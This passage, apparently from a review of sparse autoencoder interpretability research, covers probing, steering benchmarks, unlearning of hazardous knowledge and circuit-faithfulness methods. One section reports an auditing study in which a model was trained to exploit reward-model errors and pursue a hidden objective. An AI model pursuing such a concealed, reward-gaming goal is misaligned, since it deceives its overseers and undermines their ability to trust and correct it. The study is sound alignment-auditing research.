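*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used probes with one, two or five latents to test a change to SAE training. The new SAE and an ordinary one for Pythia-160M matched closely in reconstruction and sparsity, and the probes showed no gain from the change. The test compared only one pair of SAEs, but the researchers had fixed their main analysis in advance. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the SAE with a sparse-coding method designed to learn more consistent dictionaries from one training run to the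 next. On the same datasets, it performed close to the best SAEs with one or five latents. In the tests by Vafaii and colleagues, one SAE for Gemma 2 2B had an average AUROC of 0.79 with one latent and 0.86 with five. These results mostly compare dictionaries with each other, so they don't show whether any of the dictionaries would outperform a dense probe.

Two other papers do include classifiers on the original activations. On a small collection of photographs, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.998 for a linear classifier and 0.897 for the best combination of SAE latents. The classifier made more use of the labels, and its score was measured on its training data, so the true gap may be smaller.

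Barin-Pacela and colleagues took the older dictionary learning method that had beaten SAEs on small synthetic problems and tested it on language model activations. They gave each classifier the dictionary's full output rather than a few selected latents, and averaged accuracy over eight text datasets.

| Input to the classifier | Gemma 2 2B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 95.62% | 92.21% |
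| SAE latents | 94.63% | 92.21% |
| Older dictionary method | 95.79% | 92.38% |

The older method outperformed the SAE on all eight datasets for Gemma and the raw activations on six. It beat the raw activations by less than 0.2 percentage points in both models, too little to matter much in practice. But it beat the SAE on Gemma by more than a percentage point, which shows that a sparse dictionary can keep information that this SAE lost. The training and test texts were of the same kind, so the experiment didn't test out-of-distribution detection.

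### Why a sparse probe might lose

One possible reason for a sparse probe's poor result is that the model has no single feature for the concept. In that case, the probe would do badly even with a perfect SAE. Suppose there are 50 equally common kinds of harmful request, the model has one feature for each, and an SAE has found them all. A probe with five latents would detect 10% of harmful requests and have an AUROC of 0.55. With 20 latents, its AUROC would be 0.70. A dense probe could combine all 50 directions. Harmful intent in Gemma can't be spread out this evenly, though, because five latents were enough to close most of the gap.

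It's also possible that the model has the feature but the SAE failed to learn it properly. Smith and colleagues' probe scored lower on SAE reconstructions than on the original activations, which supports this explanation because the probe wasn't limited to a few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that dense probes detected features better than SAEs did in synthetic data, where the features were known to be basic. Kantamneni and colleagues found a clear example in Gemma, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when they translated the text into French. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase.

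Sparse selection can also pick up the spurious cues it was supposed to avoid, because an SAE has latents for those cues too. Very small training sets make this worse. If 1,000 latents are each active on a random 5% of prompts, about two of them will perfectly separate two positive examples from two negative ones by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a similar explanation for the good probing scores of SAEs with frozen random parts.

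Kantamneni and colleagues tested for spurious cues on three of the datasets with changed data. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then dropped the least relevant ones. On two of the datasets, keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. The change in data had lowered it by much more, so spurious latents were not the main problem. For the harmful-intent task, Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes.

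A study could separate these causes by training several probes on the same examples and testing them on the same out-of-distribution data:

| Comparison | What a gap would indicate |
|---|---|
| Raw activations against reconstructions | The SAE discarded relevant information |
| All latents against a few | The concept is spread over many latents |
| A few latents before and after removing irrelevant ones | The selection picked up spurious cues |

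Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, considers the third comparison a fairer test of interpretability than sparse probing alone, because in it a person or a language model uses the latents' meanings.

A gap in the second row would still have two explanations. The model might build the concept from many features, or it might have one feature that the SAE split up. Comparing SAEs of different sizes would help distinguish these, since a smaller dictionary should split features less. Researchers could also change the activations along the dense probe's direction, and separately along each latent's direction, and compare the effects on the model's later layers. If the effect of the change along the probe's direction differed from the sum of the separate effects, the model would probably be treating the concept as a unit. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest another check: repeating the probing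 on models trained to play board games, where researchers know many of the features in advance.

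## Comparing sparse autoencoders with other methods for steering, unlearning and discovery

Probes use only an SAE's encoder. Researchers can also use a latent's decoder direction to steer a model, which means pushing the model's activations along that direction to change what it writes. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic used it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into its answers whatever the question. But a simple prompt can also make a chatbot talk about a bridge, so whether latents are useful depends on how they compare with other ways of doing the same job.

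### Steering with a latent

The simplest method adds the latent's direction d to the activation vector x at every token while the model writes:

x′ = x + αd

The number α sets the strength. Another method, clamping, fixes the latent's activity at α regardless of its previous value, f. If researchers add back the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct, clamping gives x′ = x + (α − f)d.

Choosing α is difficult. If it is too small, the text doesn't change, and if it is too large, the model repeats itself or doesn't address the question. A test that only counted mentions of the bridge would give a high score to a model that wrote "bridge" over and over, so researchers have to score the quality of the text as well as the intended effect.

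Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did this with a language model as judge. It rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the answer includes the concept, whether it relates to the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any question makes the whole score zero, so a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores 0. An ordinary average would give that answer 1.33.

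### AxBench

The benchmark covers the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website with written explanations of the latents in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. For each concept, they generated responses to 10 instructions at 14 steering strengths. They picked the best strength using five of the instructions and tested it on the other five.

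They compared SAEs with several other methods:

- For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes in front of the user's request.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on answers that contain the concept. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations.
- Difference-in-means averages the activations on text with the concept, subtracts the average on text without it, and steers along the result.
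- ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction per concept that is good for both detection and steering.

The trained methods had up to 144 labelled examples per concept, all written by language models. The table gives the average scores at each layer.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70, 0.73 | 1.08, 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.74 |
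| LoRA | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.60, 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.30, 0.18 | 0.32, 0.16 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.19, 0.14 | 0.17 |

On the larger model, prompting scored about six to eight times as high as the SAEs did. Even difference-in-means, which only subtracts one average from another, beat them on 59% of concepts. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a single direction and scored much higher than the SAEs, so their low score doesn't come from a general limit on single-direction steering.

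The comparison depends heavily on Neuronpedia's explanations. Each concept was the written description of a latent, and the SAE used that same latent for steering. If the description was wrong, the SAE had to produce a concept that its latent didn't represent, while the other methods learned the concept from examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to name particular words and miss more abstract patterns, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

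When the labelled examples were used to choose the sparse autoencoder latent that best detected each concept, the average AUROC for detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes were among the best detectors, at 0.94, but steering along their directions scored only 0.10. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be poor at producing it.

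### Latents that detect and latents that act

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose a way to predict which latents will steer well. They first compare a latent's decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to choose its next token, which gives a list of the 20 tokens that the latent should promote. They then calculate two scores.

The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on its list. A high score means that the latent responds to the same words it points towards. The output score measures whether the latent can make the model write those words. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", strengthen the latent, and find the listed token that now ranks highest. With r as its rank, p as its probability and V as the size of the vocabulary, they compute

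(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the value without the intervention. If the token becomes the model's first choice, the score is roughly its probability.

One latent in an early layer responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Strengthening it moderately has no visible effect, but strengthening it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in a late layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it makes the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

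Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma 2, latents in the first half of the model mostly have high input scores, and those in the last third mostly have high output scores. Latents in between tend to score low on both. People usually label latents from the text that activates them, which is weak evidence of what the latents will do when strengthened.

Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only the latents whose output score passed a threshold.

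| SAE result | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, all latents | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. The improvement is about threefold compared with AxBench's published scores. But the rerun scored higher than those even before filtering, and filtering raised the rerun's score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

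Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores were higher because they used different instructions or because language model judges are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seem to have averaged each rating over the answers before taking the harmonic mean. According to *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages over answers. Suppose that one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction (ratings of 2, 0 and 2), and another does the reverse (0, 2 and 2). Each answer scores 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging the ratings first can never give a lower score, so it may account for part of the difference.

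The filter also drops any concept whose latent has a low output score, rather than finding a better latent for it. The sparse autoencoder's average therefore covers only the remaining concepts, while the scores for prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 still come from AxBench's full list. The remaining concepts could be easier for every method, for instance because they are concrete words. A fair comparison would score all the methods on the same reduced list.

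The reply therefore supports a narrower reading of AxBench. Its SAE scores are for latents paired with automatically written descriptions, and many of those latents were unsuited to steering. Someone who can choose among latents will do better than the scores suggest. The reply doesn't overturn the ranking, because the best score after filtering, 0.546, is about half of prompting's score.

### Better labels for the same latents

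Jørgensen and Hansen instead replaced the descriptions with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others. After discarding rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with each latent and had a judge check the output for the tag.

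On several forums, the SAEs scored about the same as LoRA's published score in AxBench. This comparison has the same weakness as the previous one, because the LoRA score is for different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested prompting on their own tags, and it beat the SAEs overall. Prompting scored higher than it had in AxBench, which suggests that the tags were easier concepts. On the concept rating alone, the latents did nearly as well as prompting at bringing up the right topic, but they did more harm to the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

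Two of their checks help explain the earlier results. When they steered with 100 random latents under their Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were close to AxBench's, so the original result seems sound for those descriptions. When they left out the output score, performance fell only modestly, which is surprising if, as Arad and colleagues argue, what activates a latent is a poor guide to how well it steers. The method for matching latents to concepts may matter more than either paper's explanation implies. Jørgensen and Hansen required a latent to be active across much of a post, which favours topics over single words.

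Choosing which SAE latents to steer with remains an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking those with the highest statistical scores is not the best method. Latents whose directions are close to that of a probe for the target behaviour tend to steer about equally well. This fits with feature splitting, since steering with only the top-scoring latent would leave out part of a concept that is split across several latents.

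Prompting is also hard to beat on this task because developers train chat models to follow instructions. SAEs might do better where instructions work badly. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 example in which SAEs offered the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for matching text) in its code. RAVEL, the SAEBench test of whether a method can change one fact without changing others, also requires a more precise edit than AxBench does.

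### Whether a matching latent has any effect

Steering results show that a latent can respond to a concept without being able to produce it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit published in July by the independent researcher Bal (2026), found that the reverse can also happen. Bal trained a toy network to represent 32 features in 8 dimensions. The network stored the 22 most important features and dropped the other 10. He then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and matched each stored feature to the latent with the closest direction. He counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90, ignoring the sign, so a latent pointing exactly the opposite way also counted.

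For each match, he checked whether the latent is active when only that feature is present, whether setting the latent to zero removes the feature from the network's output, and whether forcing the latent on adds the feature. To measure how specific an effect is, he divided the change in the target feature by the average change in the other features.

An SAE with four active latents recovered all 22 features. Setting a matched latent to zero typically changed its own feature more than 100 times as much as the others. But two of the 22 latents never activated in 500 examples of their feature, despite a similarity above 0.999.

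This happens because toy networks often store two features in opposite directions along one line. The SAE had a single latent for the line, and its ReLU let it respond to only one of the two features. The matching rule ignored the sign, so the score counted both features as recovered even though no latent responded to the second. Forcing the latent to a negative value still produced the second feature, with effects 203 and 310 times the average effect on the other features. Someone could therefore use such a latent to steer the second feature but not to monitor it.

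The audit's abstract makes a much stronger claim, that up to 77% of the features passing the similarity test in a degraded SAE had no causal effect. That figure is 17 out of 22, but the 22 are all the matched pairs, whether or not they passed. The paper names only one of the 17 as having passed. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control over training, 18 features passed and 3 of their latents were never active. The same settings had earlier recovered only about 11% of the features, so results for this SAE vary widely between training runs.

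Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small with 83 concepts, each defined by 16 handwritten prompts. Only seven concepts passed, even after he lowered the threshold to 0.5, and one of the seven latents was never active on its concept. Across the seven, the median effect of setting the latent to zero was 1.6 times as large on the target concept as on the others, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.3. Seven cases are too few to establish a rate for real models, but the experiment is a good reason to check that a latent is active when it should be before relying on it. The check takes very little compute.

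### Removing knowledge

Unlearning with an SAE means steering a model away from a body of knowledge in order to remove it. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma chat models, using a standard multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could be misused. Because a model can guess some answers, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model.

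The researchers compared how often each latent was active on text about the hazardous subject and on ordinary text. They discarded latents that were active too often on ordinary text and, from the rest, chose those most often active on the hazardous subject. Whenever a chosen latent became active, they replaced its value with a fixed negative number.

Setting latents to zero, the obvious way to delete knowledge, had no effect. Farrell and colleagues tested a single latent related to evolution and adaptation on a question it was relevant to. With the latent at zero, the model still gave the right answer with over 99% probability. At about −20, it gave a particular wrong answer with the same confidence. The information was evidently still available with the latent at zero, either through other latents or through the part of the activation that the SAE misses. Since a latent's activity is never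 negative in normal use, the method works by pushing the model into an unusual state. A model that had lost the knowledge would spread its probability across the possible answers instead of putting nearly all of it on a wrong one.

Intervening on several SAE latents at once removed much of the tested knowledge. Farrell and colleagues compared this method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text. For similar amounts of forgetting, the SAE method did more harm to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and history, but raised the loss on general web text less. They concluded that either SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve greatly to compete with RMU. RMU also has odd effects, such as making one model choose option A on 62% of the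 questions, up from 25%.

They also tested whether the latents' directions mattered, by still using the encoder to determine when to intervene but pushing along the direction of a random latent. In the newer model, this removed much less knowledge and raised the loss more, so the original directions contributed. In the older model, random directions worked just as well. There, the SAE only detected the subject, and any large disturbance would then make the model fail. Simple probes are usually better at this kind of detection. Neither method would protect a model whose weights are public, because the SAE intervention leaves the knowledge in the weights and anyone running the model could switch the intervention off.

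Two later papers claim better results. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) proposes "dynamic" SAE guardrails, and *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) clamps latents only under certain conditions. Intervening more selectively is a reasonable response to the side effects, since it leaves more unrelated text untouched. Research was continuing in September 2026, with *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026). To show that such a method works because of the latents, researchers would need to compare its side effects with those of fine-tuning at the same level of forgetting. They would also need to repeat the test with random directions in place of the latents, because a method that passed only the first test might work just because it is good at detecting when to intervene.

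### Searching for a hidden objective

In steering and unlearning, researchers already know which concept they are targeting. An SAE might be more valuable when they don't know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on documents about errors in reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. It learned the general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

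Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the objective using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

The game shows that SAEs can play a part in a successful audit, but not that they were necessary. The successful teams had several advantages over the fourth, and access to the training data was a large one. Semantic search, which ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to a query, later proved a strong baseline for the same investigation. This makes sense because the training data contained documents describing the errors in plain language, and an auditor who thought of searching for text about reward models could find them without looking inside the model. An SAE would have a clearer advantage if no document described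 the objective, or if auditors couldn't see the training data.

### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between known and unknown concepts explains why some results for SAEs are good and others bad. Detection, steering and unlearning start with a known concept. People can describe it in a prompt or collect examples of it, and SAEs lose to methods that use this information directly. In discovery, the researcher wants to find which of many possible concepts has some property, and an SAE supplies a list of candidates that is short enough to check. A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher can't say in advance that it is the answer, even if it is a familiar concept such as surprise.

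Their main example is work by Movva and colleagues on finding what makes people click on news headlines. The method has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning.
2. Select the latents whose activity predicts the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe those latents, and treat each description as a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks.

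This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, including selecting directly from the embeddings, asking a language model for ideas, and sorting the texts by topic or common phrases. People also rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

An unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. If a latent for protests misses half of the headlines about protests, a detector built on it will fail. But a researcher who has used the latent to form a hypothesis can label the headlines by other means and test the hypothesis without the SAE. This also explains why latents helped people find faults in datasets even when they made worse probes.

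Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after the results were in, so its fit with those results is weak evidence for it. They describe a comparison with rival methods only for hypothesis generation. Their other examples, such as finding how two versions of a model differ or which traits human raters reward, show that SAEs can produce interesting candidates but not that other methods would have missed them. The distinction is also unclear in practice. An auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know the answer but can guess some of the subjects involved, and those guesses were enough for semantic search to work well. In the version of the paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that SAEs are getting better results on known concepts.

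The headline study also doesn't show whether SAEs recover a language model's own features. It was meant to learn about readers, so any describable directions that predicted clicks would have been enough. Whether the features are the model's own matters more in an audit of the model, because checking hypotheses afterwards can expose false leads but can't reveal a concept missing from the list of hypotheses.

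## Testing whether features explain the model's computation

A dictionary could list every feature in a layer without showing how the model gets from a question to an answer. To test whether features explain that computation, researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that researchers think produces a particular behaviour, such as matching a verb to its subject. The components may be neurons, latents or attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). Researchers then check whether the circuit can still do the task when they disable the rest of the model.

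### Scoring a circuit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) worked out how to build circuits from latents. They trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M and tested how the model selects singular or plural verbs. Their score, m, measures how much more likely the model is to produce one form than the other. After "The teachers", for example, m could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

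To find out whether a latent matters, they run the model on "The teachers" but give the latent the value it has on "The teacher", then measure how much m changes. Testing every latent separately would take too long, so they estimate the effect by multiplying the slope of m by the change in the latent. If m rises by 0.5 for each unit of a latent's activity, and the activity would go from 3 to 1, the estimated effect is 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1. The slope can change between the two values, so they average it over ten points between them. Latents with large enough effects go into the circuit.

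Next, they set everything outside the circuit to its average activity and measure how much of the model's preference survives:

faithfulness = (m of circuit − m of empty circuit) / (m of full model − m of empty circuit)

The empty circuit is the model with every component set to its average. If the full model scores 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The formula is like the one for loss recovered, but it is applied to one behaviour instead of text in general. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that push the full model towards the wrong answer.

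A faithful circuit may be only one of several ways the model can reach the answer. To test whether it is complete, Marks and colleagues disable the circuit and apply the same formula to the rest of the model. The ideal result is 0. If the rest of the model scored 2.6 in the example above, the result would be (2.6 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.6, so the circuit would be missing much of what the model can use for the task.

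Latent circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance on verbs, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Disabling a few nodes in the latent circuits destroyed the model's performance, but hundreds of neurons had to be disabled to have the same effect.

The circuit the researchers examined most closely had a much lower faithfulness score, 0.21. It was for a task with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". They raised the threshold for including nodes to keep the circuit manageable, which left 86. They could describe a sensible procedure, in which some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry that information past the end of the clause. But most of the model's preference between singular and plural verbs came from nodes outside the circuit. For all the faithfulness scores, the researchers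 also left the first two layers intact, because latents there tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from those used to find the circuit.

### Error terms

A circuit made only of latents would omit whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues therefore treat each SAE's error term, x − x̂, as another node. In their SAEs, the errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. With the error terms included, the nodes add up to exactly what the model computes, and researchers can see how much of a behaviour passes through them.

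Error terms can raise a circuit's faithfulness without explaining anything. Suppose an SAE is so bad that none of its latents ever activates. Its error terms then contain everything that varies in the activations, and a circuit containing only those terms has a faithfulness of 1. That circuit would also look small, because each error term counts as one node even though it is a vector with as many dimensions as the layer.

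Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, and also report faithfulness without the error terms. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. Removing the errors in the outputs of attention and the MLP (the block of neurons in each layer) did less harm. The completeness result is better evidence for the latents, because disabling a few of them stopped the model from doing the task even with every error term in place. So the latents were necessary for choosing the verb but not sufficient.

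The claim that circuits of neurons have to be large is also in dispute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the opposite view.

### How the method of ablation changes the score

Faithfulness also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much this matters for the best-known circuit in a language model, which GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit, had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They had disabled whole attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average on similar sentences with three different names.

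| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Disable connections instead of whole components | Higher, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis |
| Use values from another sentence instead of averages | Lower |
| Disable components at every token, not just where the circuit leaves them out | Lower |
| Use more sentences to calculate the average | Higher |
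| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident if they had gotten such scores, and might have ended up with a different circuit.

The choice in the last row of the table can change the score considerably. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Averaging the percentages gives 75% and 200%, or about 138%. The first method makes the circuit look perfect, although it doesn't match the full model on either sentence. Real scores also varied between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

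Whether a connection counts as part of a model's true circuit can depend on how researchers test it. This happens even in tiny models that researchers compile from a program instead of training, so that the true circuit is known. One of these models computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its connections carries information about each token's position. If researchers set this connection to zero, the model loses the positions and fails. If they replace its value with one from another input, nothing changes, because the positions are the same for every input.

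Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Setting components to zero on the Mary and John sentences tests for everything the model needs, including whatever it uses to predict that a name comes next. Setting them to their average on similar sentences leaves that information in place, so it tests only how the model picks the right name. Both tests are reasonable, but a score of 0.8 on one can't be compared with 0.8 on the other.

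### Latents and neurons as causal variables

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to make such comparisons fair with *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses the same tasks, interventions and scores for every method. The first of its two parts compares methods for finding circuits in four language models, measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. One score rewards circuits for performing the task well. The other penalizes faithfulness for differing from 1 in either direction, so a circuit that does better than the model loses points. Methods that estimate effects from slopes, as Marks and colleagues do, generally did best.

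The second part is more relevant to SAEs, because it tests whether latents match the steps of a computation. Suppose researchers think a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. They write a simple program that does the same, then choose the part of the model's activations they think stores the carry. They run the model on 17 + 25 but overwrite that part with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they are right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42, as the program does when its carry changes from 1 to 0. The score is the percentage of swaps on which the model and the program agree.

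The methods differ in how they choose what to overwrite. The supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new directions that make the swaps succeed. The others use the same training examples to learn which existing units to swap, either latents from public SAEs or neurons (here meaning single coordinates of an activation vector). The baseline swaps the whole vector. The table gives average scores across the layers of Gemma 2 2B.

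| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a science quiz | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Letter of the right answer | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Carry in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons for this purpose. In their 16 comparisons across Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, neurons always had the higher average, sometimes by only one point. When each method used its best layer, latents were one point ahead in three of the comparisons.

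If latents were the model's own features, they should have come closer to DAS than neurons did, and they didn't. Latents may have been at a disadvantage because a dictionary has far more units to choose from than a layer has coordinates, which could make a good choice harder to learn from few examples. The result also doesn't show that single neurons are good units for understanding a model, because the method can select any number of coordinates and nobody has to know what each one represents. DAS did better than neurons nearly everywhere, so the best directions usually don't line up with the neurons.

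The carry shows the limits of the approach. All the scores for Gemma were at chance, possibly because Gemma doesn't carry the one at all. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that a model may store the carry in a form that no set of directions can capture. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, found that nonlinear methods substantially improved scores on this part of the benchmark. That could be because some variables aren't stored as directions, or because a more flexible method is better at making swaps succeed, whatever the model does. Like most of the tasks on which SAEs have lost to simpler tools, this one requires researchers to know which variable they are looking for.

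### Circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) start from one prompt and try to work out which latents led the model to its next token. This method, developed at Anthropic, doesn't require a hypothesis in advance.

SAEs aren't well suited to this. They show what a layer's activations contain before and after an MLP, but the MLP's neurons mix the latents together in a complicated way that depends on the input. A transcoder avoids the problem by standing in for the MLP. It has the same structure as an SAE, but it reads what goes into the MLP and predicts what comes out. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

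ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(1) lists the latents active at layer 1 and the matrix D(1→ℓ) holds the directions that they write to layer ℓ. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token, and left 21.7% of the MLP outputs unexplained. The largest one for a small 18-layer model had 10 million latents and left 11.5% unexplained.

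Substituting these predictions for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This test is demanding because errors build up from layer to layer and because the researchers left out easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident. They also left out prompts that the original got wrong.

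A model that is right half the time isn't a reliable stand-in, so researchers make a separate version for each prompt they study. This local replacement model adds back every error and keeps the original's attention patterns, which determine which tokens each token takes information from. Its output is then guaranteed to match the original's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the latents are right.

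Researchers draw an attribution graph from the local replacement model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each connection shows how much one node adds to another, calculated as the first node's activity times a fixed weight. In one example, the prompt introduces the National Digital Analytics Group and begins an abbreviation with N, and the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph shows latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each promoting latents for saying its first letter in the right place. These promote a latent for saying "DAG". An algorithm removes the less important nodes, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar latents by hand.

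### Two scores for a graph

Error terms have no incoming connections, so a chain of causes that reaches one simply stops. Two scores measure how much this matters. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error term, averaged over nodes with more weight on the influential ones. (It has nothing to do with the completeness that Marks and colleagues measure.)

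Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error term, and the latent gets 75% of its own input from the prompt and 25% from another error term. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score averages the non-error shares, 0.80 and 0.75, with a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the latent, which gives (1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or about 0.78. Longer chains have more points where error can enter, which lowers the replacement score much more than the completeness score.

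Ameisen and colleagues give an example graph, built with a cross-layer transcoder, that has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, the graph for the same prompt scored 0.37 and 0.78. The replacement scores differ largely because ordinary transcoders produce longer chains. In another example, the average path from prompt to output had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

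### Checking the graphs by intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, and the original model may work differently. So Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing latents in the original model.

Their clearest case is how Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one path works out the last digit, using a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and other paths estimate the size of the total. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the 6 in 36, Haiku confidently answered 98, as expected if the size estimate stayed the same and the last digit came from 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the latents for the 9 in 59, Haiku answered 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The experiment therefore supports separate paths better than it supports the details.

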